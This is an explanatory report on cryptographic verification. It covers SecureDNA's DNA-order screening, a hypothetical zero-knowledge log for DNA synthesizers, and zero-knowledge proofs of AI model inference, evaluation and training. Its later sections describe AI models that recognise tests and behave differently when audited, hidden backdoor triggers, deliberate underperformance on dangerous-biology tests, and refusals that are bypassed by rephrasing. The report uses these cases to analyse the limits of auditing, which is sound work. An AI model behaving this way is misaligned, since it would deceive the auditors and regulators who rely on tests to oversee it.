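Even an inspector who could read every file might not be able to tell whether a laboratory was obeying the BWC. Whether a biological agent counts as a weapon under the treaty depends on what its owner intends to do with it, and there is no fixed list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may have to grow a pathogen to develop a vaccine, and it would also have to grow the pathogen to use it as a weapon. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends this definition because it leaves room for legitimate research and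 also covers new threats, such as pathogens designed with AI. The drawbacks are that intent is hard to prove, a verification system is hard to build, and states can disagree about whether a given agent is a weapon.

Laboratories also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Many buy *synthetic DNA*, which a company or a machine makes letter by letter from a sequence the customer enters. The sequence of an unreleased enzyme or vaccine may be the most valuable thing a small firm owns. Synthesis companies can *screen* orders by comparing them with known hazards before making the DNA, but a good list of hazards could help someone cause harm. MIT News therefore describes screening as a cryptography problem in which both the trade secrets and the list need to stay secret. It adds that outsiders cannot verify that the companies in the industry's main screening consortium screen their orders, or that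 they look for the right things.

Screening DNA orders is a much narrower task than verifying treaty compliance, which depends on intent. But a computer can check whether a sequence is on a list, and it cannot check intent, which is probably why the most developed cryptographic system in biology deals with DNA orders.

### How SecureDNA screens an order

That system is SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. For *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct parts of the protocol from the source code because the written descriptions left too much out.

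The software first cuts an order into short overlapping windows. An order of 3,000 DNA letters has 2,971 windows of 30 letters each. The software also looks at short stretches of the protein the DNA would produce. The hazard list contains windows that occur in dangerous organisms but not in unrelated genes, and altered versions that the designers predict would still work. A window is either on the list or not, so nobody has to judge whether two sequences are suspiciously similar.

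The cryptography also requires exact matching, because comparing two hashes can show that two windows are identical but not that they are nearly identical.

However, ordinary hashes would protect neither side. Published genomes contain far fewer than the 2<sup>60</sup> possible windows of 30 letters, so anyone could hash every window that appears in them and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a *keyed* hash, H(s)<sup>K</sup>, which nobody can compute without the secret key K. It splits the key among several servers so that no single operator holds it.

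The small numbers from the Schnorr example, modulo 23 with exponents modulo 11, are enough to show how this works. Suppose that a window hashes to 3 and the key is 5:

1. The synthesis provider picks a random number, 4, and computes 3<sup>4</sup>, which leaves 12 modulo 23. This step is called *blinding*. The provider sends 12 to the key servers.
2. Three servers hold the key shares 9, 2 and 6. The first two raise 12 to the power of their own shares and return 4 and 6.
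3. The provider combines the answers by squaring the first and dividing by the second. Modulo 23, 4² ÷ 6 is 18, which is the same as 12<sup>5</sup>.
4. The provider removes the blinding by raising 18 to the power 3, because 4 × 3 leaves 1 modulo 11. The result is 13, which equals 3<sup>5</sup>, the keyed hash of the window.
5. The provider sends 13 to a database of hazards that SecureDNA has hashed with the same key. The database returns a match or no match.

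The shares are points on the line 5 + 4x modulo 11, at x = 1, 2 and 3, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two servers can together perform the computation that needs the key, but one share alone is consistent with every possible key. The blinding hides the window just as well, because the provider could have sent any of the ten powers of 2 other than 1 with equal probability, depending on the random number.

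The parties see the following:

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own order and the verdict | The hazard list, the key |
| Synthesis provider | The whole order, the keyed hashes and the verdict | The key, and the hazard list except where an order matches it |
| Key servers | Blinded windows, and how many there are | The windows, their keyed hashes, the verdict |
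| Hashed database | Keyed hashes, and which of them match | The text of windows that do not match |
| Curator of the list | The hazards in readable form | The orders |

SecureDNA thus hides an order from everyone except the customer and the company that makes the DNA, which has to know what to make. If a laboratory prints DNA on its own machine, it is both customer and maker, so no other company sees the sequence.

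When a window matches, both the provider and the database operator learn that the order contains a listed hazard. The other windows reach the database only as meaningless numbers, but the same window always gives the same number, so the operator could notice that two orders share a stretch of DNA. If the operator also obtained enough key shares, it could hash every published gene and recognise many of the orders. The secrecy of orders therefore depends on separate parties running the key servers.

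Some laboratories have good reasons to order listed sequences. For them, a biosafety officer signs an electronic permit that names the sequences, and the customer confirms each order with a one-time code from a physical device.

### What protects the answer

SecureDNA's secrecy comes from the blinding and the split key, not from zero-knowledge proofs, although Baum and colleagues use the word "verifiably" in the title of their 2024 description. In their security analysis, they assume that the parties follow the protocol, and they mention zero-knowledge proofs only in a footnote, as an optional addition.

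The protocol in use also addresses the risk that a corrupt key server could return a wrong number, so that the hash of a dangerous window would match nothing in the database. The textbook remedy is for every server to attach a zero-knowledge proof, similar to Schnorr's, that it used the right key share. In *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues, including the zero-knowledge experts Ivan Damgård and Adi Shamir, looked for a more efficient alternative to these proofs.

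In their method, the provider adds a question whose answer it already knows. With the key 5 again, the servers have published 2<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. The provider picks another random number, 3, and raises both 2 and 9 to that power, which leaves 8 and 16. It now knows that honest servers would turn 8 into 16, although it still does not know the key. It then adds a decoy, 18, to the order, because 18 times the real window's value, 3, leaves 8. After blinding, the servers cannot tell the decoy from the real window. Honest servers would return 3 for the decoy and 13 for the window, and 3 × 13 = 39 leaves the expected 16. A wrong answer to either would almost certainly make the product wrong.

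A server could cheat only by making several errors cancel out. Baum and colleagues show that this would require solving a problem closely related to those that much of public-key cryptography assumes are hard. They also describe a slightly slower version that does not need this assumption.

For an order with 2,971 windows, each server computes 2,972 powers instead of 2,971. In the team's tests, the extra computation was always below 5 per cent. Zero-knowledge proofs would at least double the number of powers each server has to compute. This difference is a good reason to leave the proofs out of a free service that hopes to screen the world's DNA orders.

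But the check convinces only the provider, who chose the random numbers. It also assumes that the provider's software follows the protocol. That is reasonable when an honest company wants to avoid making something dangerous for a stranger, but an inspector can't assume it, because the provider is then the party under suspicion. A malicious provider can make any sequence it likes, which Sherman and colleagues list as one of the system's inherent limits.

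Version 1.1.0 of the software comes closer to what an inspector would need. In an optional mode, the provider sends the database a hash of the query and gets back a signed record of the hash, the answer and some other details. The provider can keep this record to show later that it screened the order. The record uses an ordinary digital signature, so an outsider has to trust the database's signing key. The outsider would also have to see the sequence to connect the record with the DNA the provider made, unless the provider could prove the connection without revealing the sequence.

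SecureDNA also concentrates trust in the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the hash key, issues the certificates that identify the participants, and distributes the software. A company may accept that more readily than a government that suspects the foundation's host country or its funders. Sherman and colleagues also found that the servers could not reliably verify which provider they were communicating with, which weakened the query limits that help keep the hazard list secret. They judged the risk low, and version 1.1.0 fixes the flaw. The mathematical proofs for SecureDNA had not revealed it because they cover only the abstract cryptography, not the messages around it. The SecureDNA team also told Sherman and colleagues that it relies heavily on monitoring software. It has not published that software, so an outside verifier would have to take it on trust.

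### How often it is right

A proof that an order passed screening is only as good as the screening. Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. This is a good test of false alarms, which matter because each one takes up an expert's time. It is a weak test of missed hazards, since real orders contain few hazards, and the paper reports no miss rate. Sherman and colleagues describe the system as working in nearly real time.

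The evidence on misses comes from laboratory tests of the matching method. According to the abstract SecureDNA publishes, the researchers chose nine windows in M13, a virus that infects bacteria. They made about 21,000 attempts to evade detection at each window by building altered versions and measuring which still produced a working virus. From the results, they estimated that a test database for regulated pathogens would stop 99.999 per cent of the altered sequences that still worked. The figure is impressive, but it extrapolates from one harmless virus to very different organisms, and the people who designed the method also tested it.

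More independent tests now exist. Since August 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, has issued a monthly set of 1,000 sequences for testing screening tools. SecureDNA is one of its partners. Each set has 200 known hazards, 200 sequences known to be harmless and 600 that NIST does not grade. If a tool catches all 200 hazards, one can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5 per cent of hazards of that kind. A verifier could ask for this result alongside any proof, and the result would not reveal any customer's order.

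### Proposals for proofs between laboratories

Public proposals for zero-knowledge proofs between biology laboratories are few and brief, and none seems to have led to a protocol in use. The clearest related plan is on a researcher's project page, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Clinical Research*, which proposes that hospitals prove to each other how they analysed patient data. A hospital could show that it applied the agreed rules for including patients, or that a statistical test gave the reported result, without sharing any patient's record. These hospitals want to work together, however, and the proof would not stop one of them from inventing patients.

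*DNA Provenance Passport*, a short project report, is closer to biosecurity. It would attach a signed hash to a DNA sequence as evidence of its origin, so that legitimate researchers run into fewer false alarms. The report calls this "zero-knowledge", but a signed hash shows only that somebody vouched for a particular sequence, and proves nothing about what the sequence does. Other researchers have suggested keeping laboratory records on a blockchain. That would make the records hard to change later, as a commitment does, but would prove nothing about their contents.

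Fisch, Freund and Naor's zero-knowledge protocol compares physical DNA samples, but it does not show what a laboratory has been making.

### An illustration: the synthesizer's log

The following design is hypothetical, but its parts resemble things that exist. Some laboratories have *benchtop synthesizers*, which print DNA on site. NTI (2023) notes that many ideas for overseeing these machines depend on the manufacturers to screen users and sequences. According to Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a 2024 US government framework asked makers of synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers to keep records of orders and screening. The government began rewriting the framework in 2025.

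Suppose two laboratories in rival countries each want to know that the other is not printing dangerous DNA. They agree on a type of machine, a screening service and a list of hazardous windows. The manufacturer seals a signing key inside each machine. Before every job, the laboratory screens the sequence and receives a signed record containing the result, the time and a salted hash of the sequence. After the job, the machine signs a log entry with a running number, the time and the full sequence it printed. The laboratory puts the entries, each with its own salt, into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.

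At the end of the year the other laboratory, as verifier, sends a random number, and the machine signs it together with its current job count, say 1,000. The laboratory cannot send an old count, because the random number is new. It then proves the following statement, with the log entries and screening records as its witness: "I know 1,000 entries such that

1. they are all in the published tree, and their running numbers go from 1 to 1,000 without a gap;
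2. each one has a valid signature from this machine;
3. for each one there is a screening record for the same sequence, signed before the machine printed it, with the result 'no match';
4. none of the sequences contains a window from the agreed list."

The third condition relies on the screening service, whose list may be secret. The fourth covers a list that both laboratories can read and does not require them to trust anyone's answer.

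A proof can show that a sequence is absent from an alphabetical list by identifying the two neighbouring entries between which it would have to stand, just as a reader can check that a word is missing from a dictionary. For example, if windows are only three letters long and the agreed list is ACC, CAT, GTA, a machine that has printed GATT must show that GAT and ATT are not on the list. GAT would stand between CAT and GTA, and ATT between ACC and CAT. Both pairs are neighbours on the list, so neither window is on it. A real proof would also check the opposite strand of the DNA.

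The prover does this inside the proof, where the verifier cannot see the windows. If each of the 1,000 sequences has 1,500 letters, they contain about 2.9 million windows of 30 letters, counting both strands. If the agreed list has a million entries and is stored in a Merkle tree, each window would need two paths of twenty hashes, or nearly 120 million hashes for all the windows. It takes less computation to sort the windows and the list together into one column of about 3.9 million entries, each marked with its source. The equations check that every entry is in order relative to the next, and that no window from the log equals a neighbouring entry from the list. The comparison of products that lookup arguments use can then show that the sorting neither added nor removed entries. Nobody seems to have built and timed this, so how much computation it takes in practice is unknown.

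The verifier would learn the number of jobs and whether the four conditions held. From the number alone, a competitor could see that a laboratory had doubled its output. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed number of slots and letting the laboratory fill the unused ones with empty entries.

### Who chooses the list

The meaning of the proof in this example depends on the agreed list, and each side has a reason to distrust the other's suggestions. A laboratory trying to steal trade secrets could propose windows from a rival's suspected product and present them as hazards. If the rival then failed to give a proof, the laboratory would know that at least one of its guesses was right. It could narrow down which one by changing the list slightly every month. Both sides should require a published reason for every entry and limit how often anyone can add new ones.

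A readable list also carries a risk, because someone who knows exactly which altered sequences are on it has a better idea of what it leaves out. When Sherman and colleagues presented their findings, the SecureDNA team told them that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team was more concerned about the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if secrecy weren't needed.

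The two laboratories could compromise by using public entries for the fourth condition and leaving the sensitive ones to the screening service. They would then have to trust the service for the newest and least known hazards. Two governments might also refuse to tell any shared service about a danger their own scientists had discovered.

### What the log leaves out

The proof covers only one machine, so the running numbers would expose a deleted entry but not a second synthesizer in another building. The manufacturer could give both sides a register of the machines it has sold, but this would not include home-made machines or those from other makers. A laboratory could also order DNA by post. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in several tests some providers screened orders badly or not at all. It estimates that about 80 per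 cent of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Undeclared sources of DNA are hard to rule out, and states face the same difficulty with undeclared computing.

The proof also assumes that the machine accurately recorded what it printed. That assumption depends on the seal and the signing key, which are as weak as any other sensor held by the party it monitors. The laboratory could keep a small sample from each job so that inspectors could pick some at random and read their DNA. This would reveal the sequences of those samples, so the laboratories might agree to let a trusted third party read them and report only whether each sample matches its log entry.

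A laboratory also doesn't need to synthesize DNA to work with a dangerous organism. It can grow one from a patient, an animal or an existing culture collection. The large state weapons programmes of the twentieth century began long before anybody could order a gene, and they used natural strains. A laboratory that did the same today could still prove that its synthesizer had made nothing dangerous. To detect this kind of work, inspectors would have to check freezers, growth equipment and purchases, and they would face the same problems of sampling and custody as in warhead inspections.

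The treaty depends on the purpose of the work, which none of the four conditions tests. This becomes a practical problem once the laboratories allow exceptions. A vaccine laboratory may need a listed sequence, so the third and fourth conditions would have to accept an entry with a valid permit. Without naming the sequence, the proof could show that a permit existed and that its signer was on an agreed register, but not whether the signer had understood the project or the laboratory kept to it. If a government controls both the laboratory and the officer who signs its permits, the proof would do little to reassure a rival.

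Finally, the list cannot include every hazard. Asimov Press explains that scientists cannot yet predict what a DNA sequence will do in an unfamiliar organism from the sequence alone, so nobody can list in advance every sequence that would make a microbe more harmful. AI-redesigned proteins have also exposed gaps in screening that relies on similarity to known hazards. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the company's researchers worked with synthesis companies and others to distribute patches before making the problem public.

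The log can help somewhat with new hazards if the laboratory keeps it. The published root fixes what the log contained, so the laboratory can prove the fourth condition again whenever the parties add hazards to the list. If it printed something in good faith that later turns out to be dangerous, the new proof will fail. The laboratory would then have to open that one entry and explain it, and the parties should agree beforehand on who may see it.

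## Proving what an AI model does

A list of hazards is easy to put into a program that a proof can check. A language model is a much larger program, with billions of numbers called *weights* or parameters. Training produces these numbers, and many companies guard them as their main trade secret. A customer who sends a question to such a model sees only the answer. *zkGPT* addresses the concern that a company could save money by secretly answering with a smaller model. Regulators have a similar problem when a developer announces a test score that no outsider can reproduce.

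A developer might therefore want to prove one of two claims:

- *Inference*: "This output came from the committed model, given this input."
- *Evaluation*: "The committed model scores v on this test."

Peng and colleagues call the corresponding proofs verifiable inference and verifiable testing. In both, the developer is the prover and the weights are part of the witness. An evaluation is a series of inferences plus a program that scores the outputs, so both proofs require proving a *forward pass*, one run of the model from input to output.

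### Proving one forward pass

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by tables of weights, combines information from different tokens (a step called *attention*), and applies curved functions called *activation functions*. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

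To prove a forward pass, the developer converts the weights to integers and makes a polynomial commitment to them. It then runs the model on these integers and commits to the intermediate values. The proof starts at the output and works backwards.

Take a tiny layer with the inputs 3 and 5 and two outputs. The weights for input 3 are 2 and 4, and the weights for input 5 are 1 and 6. The outputs are then 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11 and 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42. Working modulo 97, the parties check both outputs together:

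1. The outputs are the values of the line 11 + 31u at u = 0 and u = 1. The verifier picks a random u, say 2, which gives 73.
2. The weights for each input also lie on a line, 2 + 2u for the first and 1 + 5u for the second. At u = 2 these give 6 and 11, so the prover has to show that 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73.
3. The parties use sumcheck on this sum. The inputs 3 and 5 lie on the line 3 + 2t, and the combined weights 6 and 11 lie on 6 + 5t. The prover sends the product of the two lines, 18 + 27t + 10t². The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 18 and 55, add up to 73.
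4. The verifier picks t = 4, where the product leaves 92. The prover says that the input line is 11 there and the weight line is 26, and the verifier checks that 11 × 26 also leaves 92.

This leaves one claim about the weights and one about the layer's inputs. The prover settles the first by opening the commitment at that point. The inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so the second claim becomes the starting point for checking that layer. If the prover had reported 43 instead of 42, its line would have matched the true one only at u = 0, and it would almost certainly have had to defend a false claim in every layer below.

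The activation functions use lookup tables. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the verifier to rebuild these tables itself, because a prover who chose the tables could change which functions they represent.

Attention also needs *softmax*, which uses exponentials to turn a row of scores into shares that add up to one. A table of every possible exponential would be too large, so the prover can split each score into digits and use a small table for each digit. For example, e<sup>−3.47</sup> equals e<sup>−3</sup> × e<sup>−0.4</sup> × e<sup>−0.07</sup>, so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand.

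The verifier must also check that the claim left over from each layer is exactly the claim proved next. Otherwise, the developer could give a valid proof for every layer while using unrelated data in each. After the last proof, the remaining claim is about the input text, which the verifier already has.

The prover keeps the weights secret by masking the sumcheck messages and adding randomness to the commitments. Weights rounded to integers take few different values, so they would otherwise be easy to guess.

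Each forward pass produces one new token, so an answer of 500 tokens needs 500 passes over a growing text. Two recent systems, DeepProve and zkAgent, prove the whole generated sequence at once instead of proving each pass separately.

### Why the proof takes so much longer than the answer

Xia and colleagues tested zkLLM, a 2024 system for proving forward passes, on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer normally. They identify four reasons why such proofs are slow.

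AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers quickly. Proof systems based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many smaller operations. Until recently, provers also did not use the circuits that make these chips fast at multiplying matrices.

The witness is also far larger than the model, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value, while a computer can normally discard most of them soon after use. For a text of 512 tokens, a layer with 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) computes 32 × 512 × 512, or about 8.4 million, scores. A text twice as long needs four times as many. In the benchmarks by Liang and colleagues, softmax alone took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time.

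The prover must then commit to all this data. According to Xia and colleagues, one hash-based method takes 463 seconds on a powerful server CPU to commit to a single polynomial with 2<sup>28</sup> coefficients and prove one of its values. The developer can reuse the commitment to the weights, but needs new commitments to the intermediate values for every proof. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning (a short additional training run), proving values of the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 or 2,048 tokens, while the time for the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds.

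Finally, if the data do not fit into the chip's memory, the prover has to move them in and out. These transfers took at most 8 per cent of the proving time where Xia and colleagues could measure them. Running out of memory was a bigger problem because it stopped the proof. DeepProve used 260 gigabytes of the server's main memory for a 1,024-token text, although the model had only 270 million parameters. It failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration the researchers tried.

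### What the published systems report

Xia and colleagues collected developers' reports of the resources these systems need. GPT-2 is a small OpenAI model from 2019. The A100 is an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 seconds, or just over 13 minutes, for a pass over 2,048 tokens |
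| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 seconds per inference |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | CPU server | About 0.3 seconds per generated token |

These figures do not show which system is fastest. zkLLM's time divided by the length of the text is about 0.39 seconds per token, close to zkAgent's figure, although zkLLM's model is about a hundred times larger. But zkLLM ran on a GPU and proved one pass over an existing text, while zkAgent ran on a CPU and proved text that the model had generated. The systems also differ in their security levels and number formats. Xia and colleagues had to infer zkGPT's input length, 32 tokens, from the size of its matrices.

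They also repeated some of the measurements. DeepProve proved 57 tokens per minute on their computer, compared with the reported 64 for the same setting. For zkLLM, they estimated that proving a complete pass of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the reported time for the larger model. They used a modified version of the public code and a different type of A100, so this was not an exact replication.

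Xia and colleagues also found a more serious problem in the zkLLM code they used. It rejected corrupted intermediate values but still accepted a proof after they changed the weights, because it did not tie the weights to the claim it was proving. They describe this as a limitation of the code, so it does not show that the published protocol is unsound. But the main purpose of such a proof is to rule out a substituted model, and a customer who relied on this code could not do that.

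### The claim of 53 tokens a second

Attestable, an Israeli company founded by three mathematicians in 2025, reports a much faster result. It says it can prove the output of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens per second. That is about twenty times zkLLM's rate, for a model more than twice as large, though on a newer GPU.

Xia and colleagues trace the figure to a post on the company's blog and note that it is not peer-reviewed. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the consultancy noze, quotes the post at length. Attestable measured the speed on a single H100 GPU with one sequence of 16,000 tokens, and called the figures "alpha results". The proofs were between 4.35 and 7.92 mebibytes, and a CPU could verify them in less than 0.7 seconds. At 53 tokens per second, the full sequence would take about five minutes, but the post doesn't give the total proving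 time or the memory required.

The claim concerns inference, so even if it is correct, it does not show how well or safely the model behaves. It also applies to a modified version of the model that uses 8-bit integers for matrix multiplication. According to the post, the other operations use floating-point numbers, the usual format for AI models, though noze points out that the post describes the limits of this approach inconsistently.

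It is unclear whether these proofs hide anything. Google publishes Gemma 4's weights, so the benchmark had no secret model to protect. Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, a newspaper report from August 2026, repeats Attestable's claim that its proofs keep both the model and sensitive information confidential. But the blog post does not name the proof system or include a security analysis, so outsiders cannot check whether the proofs are sound or keep anything secret. Calling them zero-knowledge does not show that they do, because people use the term loosely, as Allen and colleagues describe. As of 12 August, the company had released nothing that would let others repeat the measurements.

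### Committing before the test

Inference proofs show which model gave an answer, but a regulator may be more interested in how the model performs on a test. Earlier systems could audit only much smaller models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, ZkAudit, which supports an image-recognition network and a recommendation model. ZkAudit can check for censorship or copyrighted training material, among other things, without revealing the weights or training data.

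zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, applies this idea to language models. The letters "PoT" stand for "proof of training", but the system does not prove how the developer trained the model. It proves the finished model's score on a test, which avoids the much larger cost of proving every training step.

If the developer knew the questions in advance, it could train the model to do well on them and badly on everything else. Liang and colleagues prevent this by having the auditor, who acts as the verifier, choose the questions last:

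1. The auditor chooses the objective, meaning the formula for the score, and the range of scores it will accept. The developer turns the model's architecture and this formula into equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts, and commits to the score and the intermediate values.
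5. The developer proves each layer, from the last to the first.
6. The auditor checks the proofs and the links between them, and accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

This is the same principle as in the warhead inspections, where the host has to prepare the detectors before the inspector assigns them.

The standard objective measures how well the model predicts the next token. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one quarter gives about 1.39. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which further training on biomedical text reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 27 to 37 per cent. A proof could confirm a change of this size without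 revealing the new weights.

The same proof of the forward pass works for other objectives. A fairness test could compare the model's losses on texts about two groups of people, and a safety test could measure the probability the model assigns to a refusal after a harmful request.

An auditor could also test whether the model predicts a particular text unusually well, which can be a sign that the text was in its training data. Such a test would help a copyright holder, but a rival acting as auditor could use it to learn what the developer trained on. Rivals would therefore have to agree on where the test texts may come from and how many scores the auditor may request.

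### How far the timings can be trusted

Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it takes 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second.

These times do not include committing to the weights, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate per billion parameters, would take about half an hour for the largest. The developer only has to commit to each model's weights once. A realistic test would also contain far more than 512 tokens. At 131 seconds each, a thousand texts of that length would take about 36 hours on one GPU, unless the prover could save time by combining them.

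The reported times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, not measurements of a complete proof for a real model. The researchers used synthetic numbers in matrices of the right size, and estimated some of the costs from measurements at other sizes. They had the GPU to themselves, and report that sharing it could make the same work up to 70 times slower. They plan to release their code after peer review. Until others can run it, the figures are best read as an estimate of what a complete system might achieve.

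The method also requires the auditor to know the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. Some developers keep this secret too.

The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights converted to integers. The developer may serve customers with a floating-point version that sometimes gives different answers. Xia and colleagues report that a 12-bit integer format closely preserved the output of small language models, which suggests that the copy can be faithful, but the proof does not show that it is faithful for the model under test. The parties could avoid the problem by requiring the developer to deploy the integer version.

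### When the developer deploys another model

A developer could pass the test with a cautious model and then sell access to a different one. The evaluation proof would still be valid, because it shows only how the tested model performed. To show that customers receive the tested model, the developer could prove that its answers to them come from the same committed weights.

Proving every answer would take too much computation, but the auditor could check a random sample. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system, IMMACULATE, that does this. The provider proves the sampled answers in full and commits to its record of the others with a chain of hashes. If a provider uses the wrong model for 1 per cent of requests, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests. At zkLLM's reported speed, 300 proofs of 2,048 tokens each would take about 67 hours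 on one GPU. The sample would probably miss a very rare substitution, just as the freezer inspection would probably miss a single false vial.

The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Customers must also be able to compare the answers they received with the committed record. Otherwise, the provider could send them answers from one model and record answers from another.

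Small numerical differences make this harder. Floating-point results can depend on the hardware and the order of additions, so the recorded answer may differ from the one in the proof even if the provider was honest. Tolerating these differences could give a dishonest provider some room to cheat. Xia and colleagues therefore list exact reproducibility across different hardware as an open problem.

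A commitment also does not show that the model is as capable as its size suggests. Xia and colleagues cite the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that make it equivalent to a much smaller model. For example, many models add each layer's result to its input, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. The inference proof is still valid because the provider did run the committed model. Customers would need an evaluation proof for the same commitment to know that the model performs well.

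### When the model recognises a test

In 2015, Volkswagen was found to have programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that developers could do the same with AI models. If the questions are chosen after the commitment, a developer can't prepare the model for those particular questions, but could still train it to recognise tests in general. An evaluation proof would then give the correct test score, but the model would behave differently for customers.

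A better test would use real requests, chosen at random after the model has answered them, so the model would have no information about which answers the auditor would check. The requests and answers could be part of the witness, so the auditor would not have to read customers' conversations. A second model that both sides had agreed on could rate each answer, and the developer could prove these ratings too. Researchers are already working on this part with VRMaaS, the system mentioned earlier for proving a rating model's scores. The auditor would then learn, for instance, that none of the 300 chosen answers was rated above the danger threshold.

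This would be good evidence against common misbehaviour, provided the rating model is reliable. It would not detect a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase, because ordinary requests would never contain it. The auditor could not search the weights for such a trigger either, since the proof is designed to hide them.

### When the test misses the danger

Evaluation proofs are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a model solves many new problems, it clearly has some ability to solve them. But a model may fail a test about dangerous biology because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to answer badly on that topic. A differently worded question might still produce the dangerous answer.

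The formula for the score can also miss what matters. A model may give a high probability to refusing a harmful request but comply when the user rephrases it. A model that is harmless on its own may also become dangerous when a company connects it to a search engine, laboratory equipment or thousands of copies of itself. A proof of a forward pass does not cover either case. Allen and colleagues distinguish between doubting that a program produced a given output and doubting that the program reflects what people intended, and a proof of computation can address only the first doubt.

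Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety". An auditor can reduce the problem by using many different tests and choosing new questions based on earlier results. As with the synthesizer's log, the developer can reuse the old commitment when researchers discover another danger. But the developer sees the questions in every test, so the auditor needs fresh ones for the next model.

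## Proving how an AI model was trained

An evaluation proof shows how a finished model performs, but some rules concern how the developer trained it. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than about 10<sup>25</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications). A US executive order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> until the government revoked the order in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang pointed out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that both rules relied on developers to report their own totals.

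A regulator or a rival might want a developer to prove claims such as these:

- "Training this model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations."
- "The training data contained none of the documents on this list."
- "The model went through no reinforcement learning", a phase in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers.

The finished weights do not record how the model was trained in a form that a program could check, so the developer has to prove something about the training itself.

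### One training step

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them slightly, perhaps 100,000 times. Take a model with a single weight, 2, which multiplies its input by that weight. A training example says that the input 3 should give 12. One step then has three parts:

1. *Forward pass*: the model computes 3 × 2 = 6.
2. *Backward pass*: the output is off by 6 − 12 = −6. Raising the weight a little raises the output by three times as much, so the *gradient*, which shows how the error measure responds to the weight, is −6 × 3 = −18.
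3. *Update*: the developer multiplies the gradient by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result. The new weight is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, and the model now gives 11.4.

The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, which is why it is also called *backpropagation*. Every matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass. One computes how to change the layer's weights, and the other computes the error to pass to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass.

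The proof has to cover the forward pass, the gradient computation and the weight update. If it covered only the forward pass, the developer could run the declared example and then set the weight to 5 to fit secret data. If it left out only the update, the developer could compute the correct gradient and ignore it. The next step must also start from the updated weight, 3.8, and its examples must come from the committed data in the committed order. Common optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, so the proof also has to track these from step to step.

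### What researchers have proved so far

Allen and colleagues credit Sanjam Garg and co-authors with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training. Their 2023 system proves the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. This model has no layers, so training it does not involve passing error back through them.

*zkDL* (2023) extended such proofs to neural networks. Its main contribution is an exact proof for both the forward and backward passes of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Kaizen (2024) proved the training of a simplified, 10-million-parameter version of the image-recognition network VGG-11. Its prover is usually reported to take about 15 minutes per training step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that its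 own method takes 6 seconds for the same task and is 220 times faster than Kaizen, which implies about 22 minutes for Kaizen. That method reruns the training instead of proving it, so it needs a trusted auditor who sees the data.

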